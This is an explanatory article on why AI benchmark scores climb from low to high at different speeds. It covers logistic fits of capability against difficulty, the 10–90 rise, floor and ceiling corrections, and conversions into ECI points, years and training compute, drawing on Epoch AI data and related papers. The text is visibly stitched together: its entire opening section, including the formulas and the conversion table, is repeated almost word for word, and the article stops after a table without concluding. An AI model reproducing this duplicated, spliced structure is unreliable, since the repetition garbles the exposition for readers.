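# Why some AI benchmarks go from low to high scores faster than others

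## What the steepness of a benchmark curve is and how it is measured

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers score AI models, usually by the share that a model solves. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a benchmark of original and very hard mathematics problems. Each problem is an item, and the model submits its answer as a short piece of Python code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Epoch AI also collects scores on dozens of other benchmarks, and most of the measurements in this section are based on that collection.

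According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to the top and the score no longer separates them. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as they rise. One example is OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems in the style of an American mathematics contest for secondary-school students. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, solves 1% of the problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solves 7%. Scores then rose much faster. OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, reached 73% in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025.

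Models can keep improving along the flat stretches at either end of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, o1 and its successor o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading. A benchmark measures progress only over a certain range of capability, and that range is much wider for some benchmarks than for others.

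The steepness of a benchmark's curve depends on how much models must improve to go from a low score to a high one, regardless of where the climb begins. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the score on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 7% to 91%, while the score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath rose from 1% to 27%. These scores alone don't establish that FrontierMath has the shallower curve. FrontierMath is harder, which shifts its curve sideways, so models reach the steep part later and GPT-5 may be only partway up it. Separating steepness from difficulty requires a mathematical model of the curve.

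### The logistic curve

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used the simplest one that seemed likely to do the job:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the AI model's capability, expressed as one number for each model, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic function σ is S-shaped and turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expression inside the brackets is zero and the score is 50%, so D is the benchmark's midpoint.

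The slope parameter, α, sets the steepness by multiplying the gap between capability and difficulty. A model whose capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if α = 1 and 98% if α = 4. Ho and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how much a benchmark's items vary in difficulty.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the formula closest to 1,324 recorded scores, which come from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method works because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks comparable. The fit does not use release dates or computing power.

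The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the formula would predict the same scores if every C and D doubled and every α halved, or if a constant were added to every C and D. The paper therefore fixes the scale by assigning WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A benchmark with a slope of 4 is four times as steep as WinoGrande. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65.

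The formula explains on average about 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, and about 81% for those with more than 40. That is a good fit for a formula that describes each AI model with a single number, though some of the remaining variation could come from models that are unusually strong in one area, such as coding. The S shape is partly a convenience, since a straight line clipped at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well.

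### The 10–90 rise

Steepness is easier to picture as a distance than as a slope parameter. The 10–90 rise is the distance along the horizontal axis between the points where a model's score is 10% and 90%, and the formula gives it directly.

Set the score to 0.9 and write x for α(C − D). Then 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) = 0.9, so e^(−x) = 1/9 and x = ln 9, about 2.20. A model scores 90%, then, when its capability is D + (ln 9)/α. The curve is symmetrical, so a score of 10% comes at D − (ln 9)/α. Subtracting one from the other:

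10–90 rise = 2 ln 9 / α = 4.39 / α

The rise does not depend on D, so two benchmarks of very different difficulty can have the same rise. The raw comparison of FrontierMath with OTIS Mock AIME could not separate difficulty from rise in this way. A steeper curve has a shorter rise because α is in the denominator.

### Correcting for the floor and the ceiling

The formula runs from 0% to 100%, and many benchmarks do not. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% by guessing. That is the floor. At the top, some items have wrong answers in the key or statements that no one could answer as intended, and those items put a ceiling below 100%. The usual remedy is to stretch the usable range back to the full one:

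corrected score = (raw score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On the four-option test, the floor is 25% from guessing, and the ceiling is 100% if the answer key is correct. Correcting for guessing rescales this range to run from 0% to 100%, so a raw 25% becomes 0% and a raw 62.5% becomes 50%. A rise from 10% to 90% in the corrected score is a rise from 32.5% to 92.5% in the raw score. The 10% and 90% points have to be located on the corrected score, because the raw score starts at about 25% and never crosses 10%.

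FrontierMath is an example of a benchmark whose ceiling was below 100%. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version after finding widespread errors. It corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and removed another 5. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* therefore gives the first version an error rate of 43% on these tiers, which puts the highest reachable score at about 57%, and rescales its scores to match. GPT-5's raw score of 27% becomes 27/57, or about 47%.

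The 57% ceiling is an estimate, and earlier evidence implied a much higher one. When Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random subsample of the problems, about 1 in 20 needed correction. With that error rate, the ceiling would be 95% and GPT-5's corrected score only 28%. The 57% estimate may be slightly too low, because it assumes that models never earn points on faulty problems, and a model might still read an ambiguous problem the way its author meant it.

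Both corrections affect the measured steepness as well as the level of the score. A curve that levels off at 57% never reaches 90%, so without the correction it has no 10–90 rise, and a logistic curve fitted to its uncorrected scores will be too shallow. An uncorrected floor causes similar problems at the bottom of the curve. From here on, the 10–90 rise refers to the corrected score.

### Three horizontal axes

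So far the horizontal axis has been capability. People more often plot benchmark scores against time or against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The length of the rise is then measured in years or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute. The same benchmark can look steep on one of these axes and shallow on another.

Epoch AI's table lists four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, all with the same publication date in July 2023. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the smallest scored 17%, the next two 34% and 42%, and the largest, ten times the size of the smallest, 70%. Because the models share a date, their scores form a vertical line when plotted against time, but a measurable slope when plotted against compute.

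The main capability scale in current use is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. One edition covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI. The ECI uses the same logistic formula, but the fitting procedure is now Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each model along with a best estimate. For instance, Epoch AI's table lists Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

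The index's scale is arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that, after the fit, a linear conversion sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score has no meaning on its own, but a gap of 10 points is meant to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. Values shift slightly as new scores come in because Epoch AI refits everything together.

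Epoch AI gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08 per ECI point. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 55 and 21.

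These slopes look much smaller than the 1 and 4 of the earlier paper only because the units differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' table (1.81 and 2.65), so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. On the paper's scale, WeirdML's slope would be about 1.9 and ARC-AGI's about 5. The conversion is approximate because the two fits use different data.

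**Training compute.** For models that share a training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data, Ho and colleagues relate capability to compute by

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k says how much capability each step in compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the recipe. The logarithm is there because compute pays off in multiples: a tenfold increase adds about the same amount of capability whether the starting point is small or large. The paper estimates k from three Llama families, at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and averages them to 0.168. Since ln 10 is about 2.30, one order of magnitude of compute adds about 0.39 units.

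That average is based on only four models per family. The authors doubt the low value from Llama 3.1 and can't explain it, but they keep it because they have no strong reason to exclude it.

Converting a curve's steepness into years requires knowing how fast the best available models improve. Using data that begin in 2023, Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

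These figures can be used to convert any slope on the paper's scale into a rise on each of the three axes. The table's conversions are calculated from the paper's parameters. The ranges in brackets come from the confidence interval for the yearly pace and from the lowest and highest k among the three families.

| Slope parameter | 10–90 rise in capability units | In years at the frontier | In orders of magnitude of compute, fixed recipe |
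|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 8.0 (6.6–9.8) | 11.4 (9.5–15.9) |
| 2 | 2.20 | 4.0 (3.3–4.9) | 5.7 (4.8–8.0) |
| 4 | 1.10 | 2.0 (1.6–2.4) | 2.8 (2.4–4.0) |

In the last row, 4.39 divided by 4 is 1.10 units, which takes two years at 0.55 units a year. Compute must grow by 1.10/0.168 = 6.5 natural-log units over the same range. Dividing by 2.30 converts this to 2.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 700.

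The compute column assumes a fixed recipe, but in practice the recipe also improves, which raises b while F grows. The compute behind frontier models therefore did not have to grow 700-fold every two years, and it grew by less than that. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone add about 0.30 units a year at constant compute, which leaves about 0.25 of the 0.55 units a year for growth in compute. With growth in compute alone, the benchmark with a slope of 4 would have needed a little over four years instead of two, and the one with a slope of 1 about 17 instead of eight. The exact split is uncertain, as the paper's own range for the algorithmic part runs from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

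## What the steepness of a benchmark curve is and how it is measured

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers score AI models, usually by the share of items a model solves. In FrontierMath, a benchmark of original and very hard mathematics problems, each item is a single problem, and the model submits its answer as a short piece of Python code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, also collects scores on dozens of other benchmarks.

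Epoch AI says benchmarks usually last one to three years before they saturate, meaning that the best models all score close to the top and the score no longer separates them. Until then, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. One example is OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems in the style of an American mathematics contest for secondary-school students. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 7%, a gain of six percentage points in fifteen months. Six months later, in December 2024, OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, reached 73%. GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025.

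Models can improve even where the curve is flat at either end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 is much more capable. At the other end, o1 and its successor o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reading. A benchmark registers progress only over a certain range of capability, and that range is much wider for some benchmarks than for others.

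A benchmark's curve is steeper when models need less improvement to go from a low score to a high one, regardless of how difficult the benchmark is. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the score on OTIS Mock AIME rose from 7% to 91%, while the score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath rose from 1% to 27%. These scores alone don't show that FrontierMath has the shallower curve. FrontierMath is harder, so models reach the steep part of its curve later, and GPT-5 may have been only partway up. Separating steepness from difficulty requires a mathematical model of the curve.

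### The logistic curve

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, chose the simplest formula that seemed likely to do the job:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the AI model's capability, a single number for each model. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expression inside the brackets is zero and the score is 50%, so D is the benchmark's midpoint.

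The slope parameter, α, sets the steepness of the curve by multiplying the gap between capability and difficulty. A model whose capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty by one unit scores 73% when α = 1 and 98% when α = 4. Ho and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how much a benchmark's items vary in difficulty.

A computer estimated C, D and α by searching for the values that bring the formula closest to 1,324 recorded scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method works because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so the benchmarks can be compared with one another. The fit doesn't use data on release dates or computing power.

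The scores alone don't determine the scale. The formula would give the same scores if every C and D doubled and every α halved, or if a constant were added to every C and D. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by assigning WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so a slope of 4 means four times as steep as WinoGrande. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65.

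The formula accounts on average for about 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 recorded scores, and about 81% on those with more than 40. That is a good fit for a formula that describes each AI model with one number, though some models could still be unusually strong in particular areas, such as coding. The S-shaped curve is partly a convenience, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well.

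### The 10–90 rise

The 10–90 rise is the distance along the horizontal axis over which a benchmark's score goes from 10% to 90%. It is easier to picture than a slope parameter, and the formula gives it directly.

Set the score to 0.9 and write x for α(C − D). Then 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) = 0.9, so e^(−x) = 1/9 and x = ln 9, about 2.20. A model scores 90%, then, when its capability is D + (ln 9)/α. The curve is symmetrical, so a score of 10% comes at D − (ln 9)/α. Subtracting one from the other:

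10–90 rise = 2 ln 9 / α = 4.39 / α

The rise does not depend on D, so two benchmarks of very different difficulty can have the same rise. This separates steepness from difficulty, which the raw comparison of FrontierMath with OTIS Mock AIME does not do. Because α is in the denominator, a steeper curve has a shorter rise.

### Correcting for the floor and the ceiling

The formula runs from 0% to 100%, and many benchmarks do not. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25% by guessing. That is the floor. At the top, some items have wrong answers in the key or faulty wording, and those items put a ceiling below 100%. The usual remedy is to stretch the usable range back to the full one:

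corrected score = (raw score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

On the four-option test, the floor is 25%, and the ceiling is 100% if the answer key is correct. Rescaling this range to run from 0% to 100% turns a raw score of 25% into a corrected score of 0%, and a raw 62.5% into 50%. Raw scores start near 25%, so they don't rise past 10% at any point, and the climb from a corrected 10% to a corrected 90% is a climb from a raw 32.5% to a raw 92.5%.

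Errors in a benchmark can lower the highest score a model can reach, as they did in FrontierMath. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, which corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and removed 5 others. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* therefore gives the first version an error rate of 43% on these tiers, which limits a model to about 57%, and rescales its scores. GPT-5's raw score of 27% becomes 27/57, or about 47%.

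This ceiling is an estimate, and it has changed a lot. Epoch AI had earlier arranged second reviews of a random subsample of the problems, which found that about 1 in 20 needed correction. With that error rate, the ceiling would be 95% and GPT-5's corrected score only 28%. The 57% ceiling may be slightly too low, because it assumes that models never earn points on faulty problems, and a model might still read an ambiguous problem the way its author meant it.

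Both corrections affect the measured steepness as well as the level of the score. Without a ceiling correction, a curve that levels off at 57% has no 10–90 rise because it never reaches 90%, and a logistic curve fitted to its points will be too shallow. An uncorrected floor causes similar errors at the low end.

### Three horizontal axes

So far the horizontal axis has been capability. People more often plot benchmark scores against time or against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The length of the rise is then measured in years or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute. The same benchmark can look steep on one of these axes and shallow on another.

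Epoch AI's table lists four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 with the same publication date in July 2023. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the smallest model scored 17%, the next two scored 34% and 42%, and the largest, which is ten times the size of the smallest, scored 70%. These scores form a vertical line when plotted against publication date, but a measurable slope when plotted against compute.

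The main capability scale in current use is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to data that Epoch AI keeps up to date. One edition covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI. The ECI uses the same logistic formula, but the fitting procedure is now Bayesian, which gives a range of plausible values for each model along with a best estimate. For instance, Epoch AI's table lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8.

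The index's scale is arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, but a gap of 10 points should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that, after the fit, a linear conversion sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* reports that when the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. Values shift slightly as new scores come in because Epoch AI refits all the data together.

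Epoch AI gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08 per ECI point. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 55 and 21.

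These slopes look much smaller than the earlier paper's 1 and 4 only because the units differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' table (1.81 and 2.65), so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points. On the paper's scale, WeirdML's slope would be about 1.9 and ARC-AGI's about 5. The conversion is approximate because the two fits use different data.

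For training compute, the link to capability runs through a second equation. Among models that share a training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data, Ho and colleagues write

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability that each natural-log unit of compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the recipe. The logarithm is there because compute pays off in multiples: a tenfold increase adds about the same amount of capability whether the starting point is small or large. The paper estimates k from three Llama families, at 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and averages them to 0.168. Since ln 10 is about 2.30, one order of magnitude of compute adds about 0.39 units. That average rests on only four models per family, and the authors are openly suspicious of the low value, which comes from Llama 3.1. They can't explain it, and they keep it because they have no strong reason to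 throw it out.

Converting capability units to years also requires knowing how fast the best available models improve. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) in data that begin in 2023.

These figures convert any slope on the paper's scale into a rise on each of the three axes. The conversions in the table are calculated from the paper's parameters. The bracketed ranges come from the confidence interval for the yearly pace and from the lowest and highest k among the three families.

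| Slope parameter | 10–90 rise in capability units | In years at the frontier | In orders of magnitude of compute, fixed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 8.0 (6.6–9.8) | 11.4 (9.5–15.9) |
| 2 | 2.20 | 4.0 (3.3–4.9) | 5.7 (4.8–8.0) |
| 4 | 1.10 | 2.0 (1.6–2.4) | 2.8 (2.4–4.0) |

In the last row, for example, the gain is 4.39/4 = 1.10 units, which takes two years at 0.55 units a year. The same gain requires 1.10/0.168 = 6.5 natural-log units of compute. Dividing by 2.30 converts this to 2.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of roughly 700.

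The compute column assumes a fixed recipe. In practice the recipe improves too, which raises b while F grows, so the two columns don't imply that developers multiply their training compute by 700 every two years. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone add about 0.30 units a year at constant compute, which leaves about 0.25 of the 0.55 units a year for growth in compute. If compute had been the only source of progress, a benchmark with a slope of 4 would have taken a little over four years instead of two, and one with a slope of 1 about 17 instead of eight. This split is uncertain, because the paper's range for the algorithmic part is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

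Better algorithms also distort a plot of scores against compute if it includes models from different years. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the plot overstates the effect of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated k this way from every model with a known compute figure and got 0.22, but they warn that the method inflates the value. With k at 0.22, the benchmark with a slope of 4 would appear to need only 2.2 orders of magnitude of compute.

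Calendar time is also an unreliable measure of steepness because the pace of progress changes. When Ho and colleagues allowed the frontier trend to change pace once, the change fell in April 2024, and the rate rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The same benchmark, with a slope of 4, would take about 3.1 years to climb at the earlier pace and 1.6 at the later one. The April 2024 result would be weak on its own, because their test has a high false-positive rate (38% on average in simulated data with no acceleration). But Epoch AI, with later data, also finds a large gap in pace. The frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. ARC-AGI's 21-point rise takes a year and a half at 14 points a year and three and a half years at 6. The years two benchmarks take to climb can therefore differ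 by a factor of two simply because models reached one before 2024 and the other after, so a comparison of the benchmarks themselves has to use the capability axis.

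## How much steepness differs from benchmark to benchmark

Among benchmarks whose scores have climbed since 2024, the 10–90 rise takes from a few months to about three years. Steepness differs less when measured against capability or compute instead of time, by roughly a factor of three or four, and those estimates depend heavily on which models are included.

### Calendar time

Two scores and two dates are enough for a rough estimate of a benchmark's rise in calendar time. The first step is to convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On a logistic curve, log-odds follow a straight line, from −2.20 at a score of 10% to +2.20 at 90%, a total change of 4.39. If the best models improve at a steady pace between the two dates, then

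10–90 rise = time elapsed × 4.39 / change in log-odds

On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, scores went from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. In log-odds, they rose from −3.48 to 1.70, a gain of 5.18 in nine months. At that rate, the rise from 10% to 90%, which is 4.39 in log-odds, takes 9 × 4.39 / 5.18 months, or a little under eight.

The table applies the same arithmetic to five more benchmarks. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments. The foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) gives a best score of 0.5% at release. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), also from the foundation, gives 62.7% for that model with the foundation's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the environments). The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness. Tier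 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and its two scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-written questions from many academic subjects, and the table covers only those without images. The scores for ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam are provisional because they still need checking against the benchmarks' own leaderboards. The other two rows use Epoch AI's table of scores, with the 57% ceiling applied to FrontierMath Tiers 1–3.

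| Benchmark | Start | End | Months | Change in log-odds | 10–90 rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 5–6 | 5.8 | 4–5 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0%, May 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 9 | 5.2 | 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 | 6.6 | 9 months |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 7%, June 2024 | 91%, August 2025 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 12 months |
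| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 1.8%, June 2024 | 47%, August 2025 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 15 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 13.4%, early 2025 | 61.4%, September 2026 | about 20 | 2.3 | about 3 years |

The last two columns are calculated from the scores and dates. Over the same months, scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 rose about four times as fast as scores on Humanity's Last Exam, so changes in the overall pace of AI progress can't explain the difference.

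The individual figures depend on the starting model, however. For OTIS Mock AIME, starting from GPT-4's 1% in March 2023 instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7% lengthens the rise from 12 months to 18. The pace also varied widely. Between June and December 2024, when o1 reached 73%, the log-odds increased fast enough to imply a full rise in seven months. The pace from o1 to GPT-5 implies more than two years. Scores would follow a logistic curve over time only if progress were steady, and the arrival of reasoning models brought a sudden jump.

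Scores near 0% or 100% are another problem, because a small change in them shifts the log-odds a lot. One more wrong answer among the 43 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4 would lower the final score to about 95% and lengthen the rise from nine months to ten. The starting score also comes from an earlier version of Tier 4, with 50 problems, which Epoch AI later corrected. If errors capped scores on that version at 57%, as on Tiers 1–3, adjusting for the cap would raise the starting score from 5% to about 9%, and the rise would again come to ten months.

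The estimate for Humanity's Last Exam is based on two scores that cover only the middle of the curve, and it assumes that the rest will follow the same line up to 100%. If faulty questions put the ceiling at 80%, for example, the rise would take about two and a half years, which would still be the longest in the table.

GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, has no row because the earliest models in Epoch AI's table date from February 2023, only a month before GPT-4 scored 92%. The table does show small models catching up. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA scored 11% in February 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 82% in July 2024. Those scores imply a rise of about 21 months at roughly constant model size.

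### Capability

Epoch AI's table also gives each model's ECI value, so steepness can be measured without dates. It has GSM8K scores for 41 models and OTIS Mock AIME scores for 85 models or model settings. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the scores against ECI gives the slope parameter, and dividing 4.39 by that slope gives the rise. By this method, the rise is about 36 ECI points for GSM8K and 19 for OTIS Mock AIME, so OTIS Mock AIME is steeper. It is also harder, with a midpoint of about 138, compared with about 107.5 for GSM8K.

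Any two models would give a quicker estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on which two are used. For GSM8K, Llama 2 7B (17%) and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (92%) imply a rise of 30 points. Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B imply 22, while Baichuan 2 7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash imply 47. The estimates for OTIS Mock AIME vary about as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 imply 13 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 imply 18, and o1 and GPT-5 imply 29.

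Using all the models narrows the range considerably, as the table shows. All of its figures are calculations from Epoch AI's data.

| Method | GSM8K, ECI points | OTIS Mock AIME, ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models, as above | 22–47 | 13–29 |
| All models, predicting log-odds from ECI | 36 | 19 |
| All models, predicting ECI from log-odds | 29 | 17 |
| Without Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 33 | – |
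| Only models with an ECI of at least 125 | – | 17 |

The second and third rows differ because neither ECI nor log-odds is measured exactly. Errors in the ECI values flatten a line that predicts log-odds from ECI, which makes the rise look too long. Predicting ECI from log-odds makes it look too short. The true length probably lies between the two, at 29–36 points for GSM8K and 17–19 for OTIS Mock AIME. These ranges don't overlap, and GSM8K's rise is nearly twice as long.

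GSM8K's rise would be almost four ECI points shorter without one unusual model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B. This very small model, specialised in programming, has an ECI of 84.5, the lowest in the table. A line fitted to the other 40 models predicts that it would score about 4% on GSM8K, but it scores 35%. Larger Qwen2.5-Coder models also do well for their ECI. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B scores 66%, while Yi-6B and Falcon-40B, whose ECIs are within a point of its own, score 33% and 25%. The six Qwen2.5-Coder models alone would give a rise of 53 points, compared with 31 for the four original LLaMA models and 33 for the four Llama 2 models.

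Different testing conditions may also make GSM8K look shallower than it is. Epoch AI ran the OTIS Mock AIME tests itself with a consistent setup, but it collected the GSM8K scores from outside sources. Ho and colleagues note that these sources generally don't use the same setup for every model. In the fits above, ECI explains about 91% of the variation in log-odds on OTIS Mock AIME and 79% on GSM8K. The two fits also use largely different models. Most of the GSM8K scores are for small open models from 2023 and 2024, and only five models have scores on both benchmarks.

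Even under a consistent setup, models with the same ECI can have very different scores on a benchmark. Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking and an April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash both have an ECI of about 138.6, but Claude scores 40% on OTIS Mock AIME and Gemini scores 73%. ECI values also come partly from the benchmark scores they predict here, so the fits aren't fully independent tests.

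FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 falls between the two, with a rise that spans roughly 22–25 points on the capability axis after the ceiling correction. That estimate comes from pairs of models, and no model in the table scores above the midpoint. Epoch AI's published slopes gave 21 points for ARC-AGI and 55 for WeirdML. The longest rise is therefore about three times the shortest.

The calendar estimates can be roughly converted to ECI points using the recent frontier pace of 14 points a year. ARC-AGI-3's rise corresponds to about 5 points, ARC-AGI-2's to 9, FrontierMath Tier 4's to 11 and Humanity's Last Exam's to 43. The first three are well below the 17–19 points of OTIS Mock AIME. Either these three benchmarks have much steeper curves than any of the fitted ones, or models improved faster on them than on AI benchmarks in general. Dates and scores alone are not enough to tell which.

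In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on two benchmarks of longer, practical tasks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. They measured general capability on a different scale, Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Fitting their published scores with the same log-odds method gives a rise of about 340 Elo points for SWE-bench Verified and 380 for Cybench.

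That difference is too small to mean much. The highest score in the data is 34% on SWE-bench Verified and 20% on Cybench, so both estimates extrapolate over most of the curve. Removing GPT-3.5 lowers the figure for SWE-bench Verified to about 225, and removing Llama 3.1 8B instead raises it to about 450. The forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made from their own fits imply the opposite order. With a simple agent setup, they expected SWE-bench Verified to go from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028, and Cybench to go from 55% to 90% by June 2027. Those forecasts correspond to 10–90 rises of a little over four years for SWE-bench Verified and about three years for Cybench.

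### Training compute

Two Llama 2 models give a direct measurement of how fast GSM8K scores rise with compute. Pimpale and colleagues list 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text for both the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so the larger model used about ten times as much compute. It scores 70% on GSM8K and the smaller one scores 17%, a difference of 2.43 in log-odds. A rise from 10% to 90% is a change of 4.39 in log-odds, so at this rate it takes 4.39 / 2.43, or about 1.8, orders of magnitude of compute.

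This is half of what the earlier conversion between scales would give. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that one order of magnitude of compute adds about 9 ECI points, so GSM8K's 33-point rise among the Llama 2 models should take about 3.6 orders. But the smallest and largest Llama 2 models are 18 ECI points apart. The conversion comes from much more capable models and evidently doesn't hold for small ones, so scores from models trained the same way are a better guide.

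Pimpale and colleagues also list scores on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. Four of them are suitable for this calculation. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks, MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a set of math competition problems, and MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects.

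The next table shows how much scores rise from a small to a large model in each family, with both models trained on the same number of tokens. The calculation assumes a floor of 10% for MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten answer options per question, and 30% for BIG-Bench Hard, which is the lowest score of any listed model.

| Models | Growth in compute | IFEval | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH Level 5 | MMLU-Pro |
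|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 9-fold | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 9-fold | 7.2 | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen1.5, 4B to 110B | 28-fold | 5.7 | 3.9 | – | 4.6 |

*10–90 rise in orders of magnitude of compute.*

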